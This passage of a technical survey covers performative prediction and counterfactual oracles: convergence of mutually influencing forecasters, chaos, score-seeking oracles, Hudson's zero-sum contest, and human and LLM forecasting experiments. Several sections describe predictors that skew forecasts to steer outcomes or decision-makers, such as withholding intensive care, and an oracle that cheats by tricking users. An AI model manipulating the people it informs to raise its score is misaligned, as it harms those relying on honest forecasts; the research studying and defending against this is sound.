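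The settled forecasts can still be badly wrong. In this hierarchy, a 0.1-point error at the central bank becomes a 2.5-point error at the broker. Errors can also grow for a while before they shrink. Mahrous and Di Pietro simulate 100 predictors, where each influences itself with strength 0.5 and influence between predictors runs in only one direction. The spectral radius is 0.5, yet the distance to the equilibrium increases at first.

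A disturbance can persist only if it travels around a loop. A single loop's effect depends on the product of the strengths along it, so one predictor may strongly influence another without preventing convergence if the influence in return is weak. For example, strengths of 5 and 0.1 give a spectral radius of about 0.71, which is below 1. A predictor that trains on outcomes affected by its own forecasts forms a loop by itself.

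The chain under the non-existence design is also a hierarchy, because the forecast for five oracles depends on the forecast for four, but not the reverse. The chain therefore finishes even in the cyberattack example.

The erasure design creates a loop when both companies publish. In the cyberattack example, the spectral radius is 1.5r, where r is the leak probability, so mutual revision converges if r is below two thirds.

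### Above a spectral radius of 1

If the response is linear, all influences have the same sign, and the spectral radius is above 1, full revision moves almost any starting forecasts away from the equilibrium until they reach a bound such as 0 or 1. Predictors that learn in some other way might do better, so Mahrous and Di Pietro ask whether any method could always succeed.

One proof uses a system with spectral radius 1 + ε, where 0 < ε ≤ 1, and a hidden fact with two possible values. Depending on the value, the equilibrium lies far to one side or equally far to the other. Each predictor sees only its own data, which are so noisy that no predictor can reliably tell the two cases apart for about 1/(2ε) rounds, or about 50 rounds when ε = 0.01. During that time, being on the wrong side adds at least a fixed amount to the loss each round, so the expected total loss grows in proportion to the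 number of rounds, whatever method the predictors use. Pooling their data wouldn't help, because the proof also covers a learner who sees all of it.

So in some systems above 1, every decentralised learner fails for a time. The theorem doesn't show that this happens in all such systems, or what happens after those rounds. The results on either side of the threshold also aren't directly comparable, because the convergence theorem assumes exact best responses, while the negative result depends on heavy noise.

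The obstacle is smaller for probabilities than for unbounded quantities. In the construction, the two possible equilibria move further apart as ε shrinks. If they had to fit between 0 and 1, the loss (half the squared error) that the proof guarantees for being on the wrong side would be at most ε²/8 per predictor per round, which is only 0.00125 at ε = 0.1.

Research on a single learner also suggests that crossing the threshold need not cause severe problems. Besides their hardness result, Anagnostides and colleagues give an efficient method for finding an approximately stable point when the feedback strength is slightly above 1. If the strength is at most 1 + ε, the method's error is on the order of ε^(1/4).

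### Partial revision

Forecasts with a steep negative slope fail to settle because each revision overshoots. A forecaster can avoid this by moving only a fraction m of the way to the response:

new p = p + m(f(p) − p).

The fixed points stay the same because the correction is zero exactly when f(p) = p. Near a fixed point, each revision now multiplies the distance to that point by 1 − m(1 − s) instead of s.

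In the cyberattack example, s = −1.5, so the factor is 1 − 2.5m, which is zero when m = 0.4. A forecast of 0.6 produces a true probability of 0.35, and moving 40 per cent of the way from 0.6 to 0.35 gives 0.5, the fixed point. Even with the cut-offs, the forecast reaches 0.5 in at most two revisions from any starting point. With any other m between 0 and 0.8, forecasts that start near the fixed point still converge to it, but more slowly.

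Partial revision converges whenever s is below 1 and m is below 2/(1 − s). If s is above 1, the factor is above 1 for every positive m, so smaller steps only slow the forecast's movement away from the fixed point. The startup's forecasts would therefore not settle at 0.8 for any positive m.

Treutlein and Hudson prove a corresponding result for gradient ascent on a proper score, with the outcome probability held fixed at each step. Under mild smoothness conditions, small enough steps converge locally to any fixed point where the slope is below 1. Under the score −(y − p)², a learning rate of 0.2 moves the forecast 40 per cent of the way to that probability. Under a logarithmic score, the same learning rate moves it a larger fraction of the way near 0 and 1 than near one half. The fraction is more than five times as large at a forecast of 0.05 as at 0.5, so a learning rate that works near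 one half can overshoot near 0 or 1.

Partial revision can lead two erasure oracles into lasting disagreement, a problem that doesn't arise with a single forecast. Suppose that each forecast is certain to reach the public if the other is hidden, and that the oracles start at 0.60 and 0.61 in the cyberattack example. If both move 40 per cent of the way to their revised forecasts each round, their average goes straight to 0.5 and the alternation stops. But the gap between them grows by 20 per cent per round, because the oracle with the higher forecast is responding to a lower one, which pushes its own forecast higher still. After about thirty rounds they are close to 0.05 and 0.95.

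If the two oracles always give identical forecasts, no gap can grow between them. A third oracle also helps if people average the forecasts they read. With the same 40 per cent revision, the gaps between the three then shrink by 10 per cent per round, and all three forecasts approach 0.5. Adding oracles reduces disagreement but not the error they share, so if all three revise fully and start from the same wrong forecast, they still overshoot together.

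Another way to steady a system, suggested by Mahrous and Di Pietro, is to penalise each predictor for moving away from a fixed reference. The penalty makes the predictor's loss more curved, which reduces the entries in its row of Γ. Unlike partial revision, it usually moves the equilibrium. In the cyberattack example, giving the reference 0.6 the same weight as accuracy halves the slope to −0.75, so identical oracles can settle at about 0.53, but the true probability is then about 0.46.

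### How partial revision can lead to chaos

Revisions small enough for a few predictors to converge may be too large when there are many. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies predictors that all forecast the same outcome, such as hedge funds forecasting a price. Each fund combines several inputs using weights that add up to 1. In the model, higher forecasts push the outcome down, and a fund with more capital has more influence. After each round, every fund shifts weight toward the inputs that would have reduced its error, and a learning rate determines the size of the shift.

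Piliouras and Yu prove that, for any given amount of influence, small enough learning rates lead to the stable equilibrium under some technical conditions. This holds even if the funds start from different weights and use somewhat different learning rates. But if the learning rate stays fixed while the funds' total influence L keeps increasing, the system eventually becomes chaotic, even with only two inputs.

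Their simulation has two inputs, and the equilibrium weight on one of them is 0.7. The funds' best response has slope −L, and near the equilibrium a learning rate of 0.05 moves each fund about 21 per cent of the way to that response at each step. Under the slope test, the weights settle if 0.21(1 + L) is below 2, so the equilibrium loses stability once L exceeds about 8.5.

If each fund adds 1 to the total influence, the weight settles at 0.7 with eight funds. With nine, it ends up alternating between about 0.57 and 0.83. With fourteen, the total influence at which Piliouras and Yu plot chaotic behaviour, tiny differences in the starting weight grow. Starting weights of 0.200 and 0.201 lead to weights about 0.01 apart after ten rounds, but to 0.52 and 0.36 after seventeen.

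Chaos here, as defined by the mathematicians Li and Yorke, means that there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two histories repeatedly come arbitrarily close together but never stay together. The proof starts all the funds with the same weights, which reduces the system to a single number, and then shows that this number can follow a cycle of length three. Li and Yorke proved that a continuous rule on an interval with such a cycle also has cycles of every length and is chaotic.

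The result requires total influence to grow as forecasters enter the market. If people average the forecasts they read, each newcomer reduces the influence of the others and L stays the same, so the result doesn't imply that every market becomes chaotic with enough forecasters.

Even in the chaotic case, the weight's average approaches 0.7 in the long run. Each round changes the weight's log-odds in proportion to the weight's distance from 0.7. Since the log-odds stay within bounds, the distances above and below 0.7 must cancel over time. In the run that starts at 0.200, the first seventeen weights already average 0.69. An observer who looked only at averages could therefore miss that the system never settles.

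### Stability on average

The funds can learn poorly even when their average is correct. On the same price data, a fund that had kept its weight at 0.7 would have made smaller errors than one whose weight moved chaotically. The standard measure of this shortfall is regret, a learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed model in hindsight. A method has no regret if its regret divided by the number of rounds T falls to zero or below as T grows.

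Farina and Perdomo's result about random mixtures depends on this measure. If every predictor uses a no-regret method, then choosing one of the T past rounds at random and using all the predictors' models from that round gives a mixture that is stable up to an error of the largest regret divided by T. The result requires bounded losses but doesn't limit how strongly the predictors influence one another, so it holds even when the spectral radius is far above 1.

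The proof is short because no-regret methods work even against an opponent who chooses each loss after seeing the latest model. People who react to a forecast are a special case. A predictor fixes its model before the outcome occurs, so the random differences between actual and expected losses average to zero, leaving only the regret.

Retraining on the whole history instead of only the latest data is one such method for suitably curved losses. Under squared error, a forecast based on all past outcomes is their average, so the nth outcome moves it only 1/n of the way toward that outcome. Each retraining is therefore a partial revision, and the steps shrink over time. After T rounds, the bound on regret per round falls roughly as log(T)/T.

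The guarantee applies to the mixture over all rounds, not to the latest forecast. The predictors' models must also come from the same round. If two companies always forecast high on the same days and low on the same days, drawing a day separately for each would sometimes pair a high forecast with a low one, a combination that never occurred and that the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also allows lasting disagreement. The two oracles that settle at 0.05 and 0.95 have no regret, because each forecast is a best response to the other.

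Treutlein and Hudson define regret more strictly. They compare the forecaster with an expert who sees each forecast and knows how people will respond to it, but doesn't know the outcome in advance. Under their conditions, regret per round goes to zero exactly when the average prediction error does. A forecaster who stays near one half against the contrarian can satisfy Farina and Perdomo's definition. But the expert would predict every outcome perfectly, so the forecaster's regret under squared error is at least 0.25 per round. Against the smoothed contrarian, whose response has a slope of −10 at one half, a forecaster who moves 10 per cent of the way toward the response at each revision converges on one half and satisfies both definitions.

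## Predictors that pursue a high score instead of an honest forecast

So far, each oracle has reported the probability it believes, given the others' forecasts. An erasure oracle also earns its highest score this way, because its operators score only forecasts that nobody has read. If they also scored forecasts that people had read, the oracle could raise its score by making the event easier to predict, even if that made its forecast less honest.

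### What a proper score rewards

As before, S(p, q) is the expected score of forecasting p when the event has probability q. Under a strictly proper rule, only the honest forecast p = q maximises it. Squared error is one such rule. Another is the logarithmic score, which is log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't. Developers train large language models on the negative of this score.

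Under any strictly proper rule, the expected score of an honest forecaster, G(q) = S(q, q), is a convex function of the event's probability q. For squared error it is −q(1 − q), which is −0.25 at q = 0.5, −0.09 at q = 0.9 and 0 when the outcome is certain. An honest forecaster therefore scores worse on coin tosses than on sunrises. This does no harm as long as the forecaster can't change q. But if people's response to the forecast p makes q equal to f(p), the forecaster's expected score is S(p, f(p)), and it can raise that score by pushing the event towards certainty. A forecast that maximises S(p, f(p)) is called performatively optimal, while a performatively stable forecast maximises the expected score when the event's probability is held fixed at the value that forecast produces.

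### A forecast of zero in the chip market

Suppose that a single oracle forecasts the chip market, where f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, and that buyers always read its answer. Its expected squared error is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The squared difference measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and f(p)(1 − f(p)) measures how unpredictable the event is.

| Forecast p | True probability f(p) | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected squared error |
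|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The total penalty simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1p, so the oracle does best by forecasting 0. It announces that a price rise is impossible, buyers order less, and the chance of a rise falls to 0.20. The honest forecast, 0.40, is the only fixed point, but it scores worse. More training on the same score wouldn't correct the 20-percentage-point error, because the oracle already has the best score available.

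Moving slightly away from a fixed point reduces accuracy very little. If the oracle lowers its forecast from 0.40 to 0.39, the inaccuracy term rises by only 0.000025, while the unpredictability term falls by about 0.001. A fixed point between 0 and 1 can therefore be optimal only in special cases. Under squared error, f must be flat there or the fixed point must be exactly 0.5, where a small change in the probability barely affects how predictable the event is.

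Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a smooth response function is drawn at random, under mild conditions on the distribution, an optimal forecast between 0 and 1 has zero probability of also being a fixed point.

They also show that no strictly proper rule avoids the problem for every response. For any fixed point p* between 0 and 1, suppose first that people make every forecast come true, so that f(p) = p. Every forecast is then accurate, and because G is strictly convex, some forecast scores higher than p*. If people's response instead leans very slightly towards p*, then p* becomes the only fixed point, but the scores change so little that the other forecast still scores higher.

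### How large the error can be

For squared error, setting the derivative of the expected score to zero shows that an optimal forecast between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − 0.5),

where f′(p) is the slope of f. If people follow the forecast, the oracle exaggerates, announcing a probability further from one half than the true one. In the share example with the weaker response, f(p) = 0.6 + 0.3(p − 0.5), the fixed point is about 0.64. The optimal forecast is 0.75, and the true probability is then 0.675.

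For straight-line responses with a slope s from 0 to 0.5, the error can be as large as s/2, which peaks at 25 percentage points when the slope is 0.5. At steeper slopes the largest possible error is (1 − s)/2, which shrinks as the slope nears 1 because people then make almost any forecast come true. So a small error is not evidence that the oracle has little influence.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated linear responses. The optimal forecast's average distance from the true probabilities was 0.10, about the same as if two of the five probabilities were each wrong by seven percentage points. Its average distance from the fixed point was 0.15.

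A different proper rule can reduce the error, which is f′(p)g(p)/g′(p) if g is the derivative of G. With an exponential rule, for which g(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio g(p)/g′(p) is 1/K everywhere, so setting K = 50 keeps the error within one percentage point for slopes of up to 0.5. But the same small misreport then lowers the oracle's expected score about 4,000 times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A model trained on this score may learn very little about events whose probability is near one half. The rule also gives higher scores for higher probabilities, so in the bank-run example it would favour the fixed point at 0.9.

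Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary in this way. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all responses of a given strength.

### How an oracle could come to count its influence

Whether training produces an oracle that pursues a high score instead of an honest forecast depends on the method. Gradient training that treats each outcome as fixed doesn't reward the oracle for influencing outcomes. But Treutlein and Hudson point out that some reinforcement learning methods try different forecasts and reinforce the ones that score highest. These methods do reward influence, because a forecast that makes the event easier to predict scores higher. Developers can also reward influence unintentionally by comparing many training set-ups and keeping the one with the best total score.

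An oracle trained on historical data, where its answers have no effect, could also learn to search for high-scoring forecasts and continue to do so once people read its answers. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists this among several possible ways predictors could come to pursue a high score, along with economic competition between them. In a comment on *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson doubts that training only on data that predictions cannot affect could produce incentives that generalise as intended.

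This doubt applies less to training with erasures, because an oracle that skews its forecasts to influence readers loses accuracy on the hidden answers that determine its score. A forecaster of past events never loses accuracy this way, because it has no readers to influence.

### Many predictors and one published average

In a prediction market, people read a combination of many forecasts. Treutlein and Hudson model this by giving each predictor i a weight wᵢ, which represents its share of the market's capital. The weights add up to 1, people read the weighted average

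p̂ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

and the event then has probability f(p̂). Each predictor knows f and chooses its own forecast to maximise its expected score. In an equilibrium without randomised forecasts,

|f(p̂) − pᵢ| ≤ wᵢ |f′(p̂) g(pᵢ) / g′(pᵢ)|.

For forecasts strictly between 0 and 1, the two sides are equal. Under squared error, g(pᵢ)/g′(pᵢ) is pᵢ − 0.5. If the slope is 0.5 and a predictor reports 0.9, the gap between its report and the true probability is its weight times 0.5 × 0.4. With weight 1 the gap is 0.2, so the true probability is 0.7. With weight 0.1 the gap is 0.02, so the true probability is 0.88.

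The gap shrinks because a predictor with a tenth of the weight has to change its own forecast by ten points to move the average by one, and it still receives the full penalty for its own inaccuracy. The table shows what happens in the chip market when predictors with equal weights are all scored by squared error.

| Number of predictors | Forecast | True probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
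| 2 | 0.300 | 0.350 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.389 | 0.394 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.001 |

When every weight is small, every forecast is close to f(p̂). The average of those forecasts is p̂, so p̂ is also close to f(p̂) and is nearly a fixed point. Competition among many small predictors therefore makes forecasts honest without removing their influence on the outcome. In the chip market, a hundred such predictors forecast about 0.40, although the chance of a price rise would be 0.80 if nobody read a forecast.

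The predictors also agree with one another, unlike two erasure oracles in a two-cycle, because everyone in the market predicts the same outcome.

How small a weight has to be depends on the slope of the response. Against the smoothed contrarian, whose response has a slope of −10 near one half, a predictor with a weight of 0.1 can still move the true probability by one point for every point it moves its forecast.

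One large predictor can make the average wrong even if all the others are honest. Suppose one company in the chip market has 80 per cent of the weight and many tiny traders share the rest. The company forecasts about 0.14, and the small traders forecast the true probability, about 0.29. The published average is then about 0.17, roughly 11 points too low.

Treutlein and Hudson note that if everyone read the small traders' forecasts instead because they seemed better, f(p̂) would no longer describe how people respond. The small traders would then have the influence, and the large company would have little left to exploit.

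### Forecasts for a decision-maker

Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast is correct, because a forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20% and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, the highest that doesn't trigger extra care. A predictor that pursues a high score would therefore keep these patients from getting the extra care that would save most of them.

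The hospital could ask instead for two conditional forecasts, one for the risk with extra care and one for the risk without it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that a correct pair of forecasts exists if the forecasts affect the patient's survival only through the choice of treatment, and no hidden factor influences both that choice and survival. They also prove that if one knows only which variables influence which, these conditions are necessary to guarantee that a correct forecast exists. If a gloomy forecast also led the patient's family to stop visiting, and this affected recovery, the guarantee would no longer hold.

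Even if a correct pair of forecasts exists, a predictor may score better with a false one. The hospital can check only the forecast for the treatment it gives. An honest forecast has an expected squared error of 0.16 if patients get extra care and only 0.09 if they don't, because a 90% risk is easier to predict than a 20% risk. A lone predictor can therefore improve its score by forecasting that extra care would raise the risk above 90%. The hospital then withholds the care and never finds out that the forecast was false.

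Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem has no general solution with a single predictor if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best and the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike. The predictor could instead be rewarded according to how good the outcome is, but then the decision-maker must specify her values in full.

### A contest that removes the reward for influence

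Hudson's solution is to have at least two predictors and to subtract from each one's score the average score of the others. With two predictors and squared error, the first one's expected score is

(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²,

where q is the true probability under the chosen action. The unpredictability term q(1 − q) has disappeared because it affects both predictors equally. Steering the hospital towards the more predictable treatment therefore gains neither of them anything.

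The contest also needs a suitable rule for combining conflicting forecasts. In the main version, the decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action and then takes the action that looks best. Hudson proves that if all predictors know the true probabilities, honest forecasting is an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action she would choose if she knew those probabilities, and each predictor is honest about that action.

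The proof uses the fact that every predictor's expected score is zero in equilibrium. Suppose both predictors forecast a 95% risk of death with extra care. If one switches to the honest 20%, the hospital believes the lower forecast and gives the care. The other's forecast is then off by 75 percentage points, so the honest predictor has an expected score of about 0.56. If instead one predictor forecasts only a 5% risk without extra care, the hospital withholds the care, and the other can score about 0.72 by forecasting the honest 90%. Since an honest predictor could score more than zero in both cases, neither is an equilibrium.

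A real hospital may find it hard to believe only the favourable forecast, because it would have to ignore a warning from the other predictor. Hudson shows that averaging the forecasts of two predictors also works if the decision-maker's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. With three or more predictors, a single honest forecast may not outweigh the others' falsely pessimistic forecasts about the best action.

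Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule with these properties must have this zero-sum form. Incentives for honest forecasts are therefore unlikely to arise by accident when several companies each train an oracle on its own accuracy.

The contest gives only a weak incentive for honesty about actions that the decision-maker doesn't take. She can strengthen this incentive by choosing at random among several actions she finds acceptable, without ever taking a disastrous one.

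### The toy experiment

Hudson tested the contest in a simulated environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the context. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities of the outcomes for each action. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences was more likely to choose actions that the forecasts made look good. To make manipulation easy to learn, Hudson let the training gradient run through the effect of a forecast on the decision-maker's choice.

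In one version of the contest, the model competed against a copy that made identical predictions. The score was always zero, but training could still improve the forecasts because it held the copy fixed. In another version, the model made two slightly different predictions by randomly switching off some of its units, and these predictions competed against each other.

Without the contest, the model became the most accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, because it steered her towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and her results stopped improving. With either version of the contest, accuracy across all actions and her results kept improving.

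Hudson then tried to remove manipulation from a model that had already learned it. Competition between two different predictions reduced manipulation faster and further than training that ignored the forecasts' effect on decisions, a statistically significant difference. Its results did not differ significantly from those of competition against an identical copy.

These results support the theorem even when the models have to learn the probabilities, which the proof assumes they already know. But the outcome in the simulation depended only on the context and the chosen action, so the experiment did not test what happens when a forecast also changes the outcome in other ways, as it does in a market with many readers.

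### What the contest leaves open about fixed points

Two companies could use the same zero-sum score for unconditional forecasts of chip prices. If buyers read the average of the two forecasts, the score leads both predictors to 0.40, the honest fixed point, instead of the 0.30 they forecast when each pursues its own score. This removes the exaggeration, but the companies still don't learn the baseline of 0.80. Treutlein and Hudson remark that subtracting another trader's score makes no difference in their market model, but that holds only for traders too small to move the outcome.

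Competition also doesn't reliably lead to a good fixed point when there are several. Suppose ten newspapers with equal weight compete in this way to predict the bank run. If all ten forecast 0.9, or all ten forecast 0.1, none can gain by changing its forecast alone. The newspapers are honest in both cases, but the bank will probably fail in the first.

Conditional forecasts avoid this only to the extent that the listed actions include everything through which a forecast can affect the outcome. In Hudson's example, a diner asks which restaurant to choose without listing the dishes. A predictor could still influence what he orders, such as by predicting that he won't enjoy his meal, so that he picks something cheap. Hudson proposes describing the actions in more detail and searching through them by repeated halving, which takes only about ten comparisons for a thousand actions.

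That works for a diner or a hospital, which chooses its own action. But chip prices depend on thousands of buyers, and no single buyer controls them all. A forecast conditional on one company's orders can still influence other buyers' orders.

The theorem also assumes that all predictors have the same information, and Hudson leaves the case of private information to future work. Rival companies' oracles are unlikely to have the same information, but two copies of one model could. However, predictors that treat their choices as linked could coordinate their forecasts, which would invalidate any analysis that holds the other forecasts fixed.

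## Experiments with forecasters who move what they forecast

Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people find the fixed point of a price that depends on their own forecasts. In a learning-to-forecast experiment, a small group predicts a price in each round. The experimenters calculate the price from the group's average forecast and pay more accurate forecasters more. They never hide a forecast, so the experiments test only part of the theory of counterfactual oracles.

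### A group that forecasts its own price

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, compared markets where high forecasts raise the price with markets where they lower it. An earlier working paper, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004), gives the details. The 78 participants, mostly students in Amsterdam, worked in 13 groups of six, and each group forecast 50 prices. If F is a group's average forecast, the price was

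(20/21)(F + 3) in the seven groups with positive feedback, and

(20/21)(123 − F) in the six groups with negative feedback,

plus a small random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first rule imitates a share market. The second imitates a crop market, where farmers who expect a high price grow more and so push the price down. Participants didn't know the equations and couldn't see one another's forecasts.

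Both rules have a fixed point at 60, with slopes of about 0.95 and −0.95. If everyone forecast the last price, the distance to 60 would shrink by about 5 per cent per round in either market. A price that started 20 away from 60 would take 39 rounds to come within 3 of it.

The groups behaved very differently from this and from each other. With negative feedback, the price in most groups settled close to 60 before the tenth round. With positive feedback, members of each group agreed with one another almost immediately, but the price drifted slowly up and down around 60, and in two groups it showed no clear sign of settling there.

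Partial revision explains much of the difference. In the crop market, a forecaster who moves about halfway from her last forecast to the last price forecasts almost exactly 60. Heemeijer and colleagues saw most members of a typical group start averaging this way by the third round. In the share market, moving halfway closes only about 2 per cent of the gap to 60 each round. Participants there tended to extrapolate trends instead, which can push the price past 60 and back.

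Forecasters in the share market also had little reason to move towards the fixed point, because any forecast they shared nearly came true. If all six members of a group forecast 80, which is 20 points above the fixed point, the price is about 79 and each is wrong by about one point. Earnings fell with the square of the error and reached zero at an error of 7, so the group still earns 98 per cent of the maximum. In the crop market, the same forecast produces a price of about 41, and nobody earns anything. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) reused this earnings rule.

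The positive-feedback markets resemble a set of companies whose oracles always leak and are repeatedly retrained on the results. But each participant's forecast makes up a sixth of the average, so raising it by one point raises the price by about 0.16. A hidden oracle's forecast does not affect the outcome that determines its score. The experiment also has no price without forecasts, so it has no baseline b. It can show whether a group approaches a fixed point, but not whether forecasting one another has drawn the group away from the answer a single counterfactual oracle would give.

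### Language models in the same markets

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues repeated the experiment with six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in each market, using versions available in spring 2024. They told the models whether the feedback was positive or negative. With negative feedback, GPT-4 took 10 to 15 rounds to settle near 60 and GPT-3.5 took about 25, compared with about ten for people. With positive feedback, GPT-4 quickly settled slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5 produced large, slow swings. The price can stay at 65 if the average forecast is only 0.25 too high in every round, and the random noise can hide an error that small.

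Convergence depended on how much of its own earlier reasoning each copy could read. Every copy saw all past prices, but GPT-4 failed to converge in either market when each copy could read only its last answer. It converged when they could read three or five earlier answers. A system of oracles may therefore fail to settle because of an implementation detail that the response function f leaves out.

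In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 newer models in a share market where participants forecast two periods ahead. The fixed point is again 60, but participants can calculate it from what they know by dividing the dividend of 3 by the interest rate of 5 per cent. The experimenters counted a bubble if the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds.

Five of the models formed bubbles, as did five of six human groups in the original experiment. Gemini-3-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5 Mini forecast 60 or close to it throughout. The other seven formed no bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased. More reasoning did not always help. Qwen3-14B formed bubbles with its reasoning mode on but not with it off. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles form only when a model is capable enough to extrapolate an accelerating trend but not to work out the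 value of the share.

This market also has many self-fulfilling paths besides a constant price of 60. If everyone expects the gap between the price and 60 to grow by 5 per cent per round, it will, until the forecasts reach an upper limit of 1,000. OpenAI's o3 formed a bubble in all six of its runs, but the price rose provably faster than such a path in only one. The bubbles of o3-mini rose faster than such a path in every run, so its forecasts were not just following a self-consistent path.

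Mixed markets were much less predictable. Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market, including two that always formed bubbles among copies of themselves. A bubble formed in about half of 50 repetitions with the same six models.

When a single Gemini-3-Flash joined five copies of Qwen3-14B, it first forecast 60, then started predicting the other forecasters and followed the trend. It made the price swings worse. It earned an average of 536 points per round out of a possible 1,300, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini in the same position. Forecasting 60 is a best response only if the others also forecast 60. An oracle that accurately predicts less capable oracles may have to join them in a forecast it would never have reached among copies of itself.

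Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, asked 50 GPT-5 agents to forecast attendance at an event. Each agent had its own value for attending, from 0 to 49, and gained a further amount β for every other person who came. If everyone expects N people, those whose own value plus βN at least covers the price will come, which is roughly

50 − price + βN

people. So β is the slope of the response. Liu and colleagues used slopes of 0.25 and 0.75, with prices that put the fixed point at 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 attendees.

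Without any history, the agents' typical error (the root mean square distance from the fixed point) was 6.7 people at the lower slope and 14.0 at the higher one. They forecast too few people when the fixed point was high and too many when it was low. Forecasters who started from half attendance and took a single step would err in the same way, with typical errors of 4.3 and 12.8. Disagreement among the agents could account for the rest of the error, though Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

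Missing information is another possible cause, since each agent's value was private. Agents with higher values expected more people to come, as if generalising from themselves. When prices moved steadily in one direction and agents could see the longest history, the errors fell to about 2 and 5. These agents came closer to the fixed point by observing outcomes than by reasoning about one another from the start. Hudson and Treutlein's argument, however, depends on oracles being able to reach it by reasoning alone.

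### How many steps people and models take

Guessing games measure how far people reason about one another's choices before anyone has seen an outcome. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), Nagel asked groups of 15 to 18 people to choose a number from 0 to 100. The winner was the person whose number was closest to a fixed multiple of the group's average. With a multiple of two thirds, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. Someone who expects an average of 50 should choose about 33, and someone who expects others to reason that way should choose about 22.

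The average first choice was 36.7. In the games with a multiple of one half or two thirds, almost half of the choices were near one or two steps from 50, at most one in ten went three or more steps, and nobody chose 0. In the games with a multiple of one half, the best choice against the actual group was about 13.5, close to the two-step answer of 12.5, so someone who stopped after two steps would have beaten someone who solved for the fixed point.

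In later rounds, people started from the previous round's average instead of 50. The most common number of reasoning steps stayed at two, but the median choice kept falling toward the equilibrium because people started from lower numbers.

In the non-existence design, forecasts one or two steps from 50 are the same as those of two or three oracles with a baseline of 50, although people stop for different reasons than a chain of oracles does.

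*Planar Beauty Contests* (Anufriev, Duffy and Panchenko, 2019) gave participants complete information about how the targets responded to their guesses, which market experiments usually withhold. Groups of ten guessed two numbers in each of 15 rounds. The target for the first number depended on the average guess for it, and the target for the second depended on both averages. All four versions of the game had the same equilibrium, at 90 and 20, but differed in how strongly each average moved its own target.

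| Slopes of the two targets in their own averages | Did groups learn the equilibrium? |
|---|---|
| Both between −1 and 1 | Yes |
| One between 0 and 1, the other below −1 | Yes |
| One between 0 and 1, the other above 1 | No |
| Both outside the range from −1 to 1 | No |

The second row is the most informative because two models wrongly predict that the guesses will move away from the equilibrium. In one, everyone fully revises her guess each round, and in the other, everyone takes the same number of reasoning steps. Anufriev and colleagues found that a model of gradual adjustment explains all four results. This matches the earlier result that partial revision can steady the guesses when the slope is steep and negative, but not when it is above 1. In the last two versions, the guesses ended up at the limits of the permitted range.

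Language models seem to take more steps than people in the basic guessing game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which frontier models guessed around 18, compared with 37 for people. With a multiple of two thirds, 18 is between two and three steps from 50, so even those models stopped well short of 0.

Teo's own experiments used Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. He concludes that training gives a model a fixed depth of reasoning for each type of game, which the model then retrieves instead of working out what the particular game requires. In a repeated game where players contribute to a common fund, people gradually gave less, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose.

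If this also held for oracles, their forecasts would depend more on the size of the model than on the number of oracles. But the Qwen 2.5 models are old and fairly small, and Gemini-3-Flash did change its approach in Saxena and colleagues' markets once it saw how the others were forecasting.

### Armstrong's four oracles

In 2019, Armstrong published a simulation that includes the erasures these experiments lack. A single oracle forecasts a quantity, giving an answer x between −5 and 5, and the average outcome is

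f(x) = 2x + 2 for x up to −1,

f(x) = x + 1 for x between −1 and 1, and

f(x) = −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 above that.

The fixed points are −2 and 4. The outcome has a standard deviation of 1 when the forecast is −2 and 4 when the forecast is 4, so even a forecast that is right on average has an expected squared error of 1 at −2 and 16 at 4. Armstrong also added a tiny region around 2.5 where the forecast is always perfect, to represent an oracle that has found a way to cheat, such as tricking its users.

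He ran each of four designs for 10,000 turns. The "deluded" oracle doesn't account for its effect on the outcome, and answers with the average of everything it has observed. The two "bandwidth" oracles try a list of permitted answers for the first 1,000 turns and then keep the one with the smallest average error. The counterfactual oracle averages only the outcomes from turns with an erasure. An erasure happens on one turn in ten and replaces the published answer with 0.

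| Design | Where its answers ended | Expected squared error there |
|---|---|---|
| Deluded | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in 30.7% | 16 at 4, 9 at −5 |
| Low bandwidth (11 whole numbers) | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in 49.7% | 1 at either |
| High bandwidth (101 values, 0.1 apart) | 2.5 | 0 |
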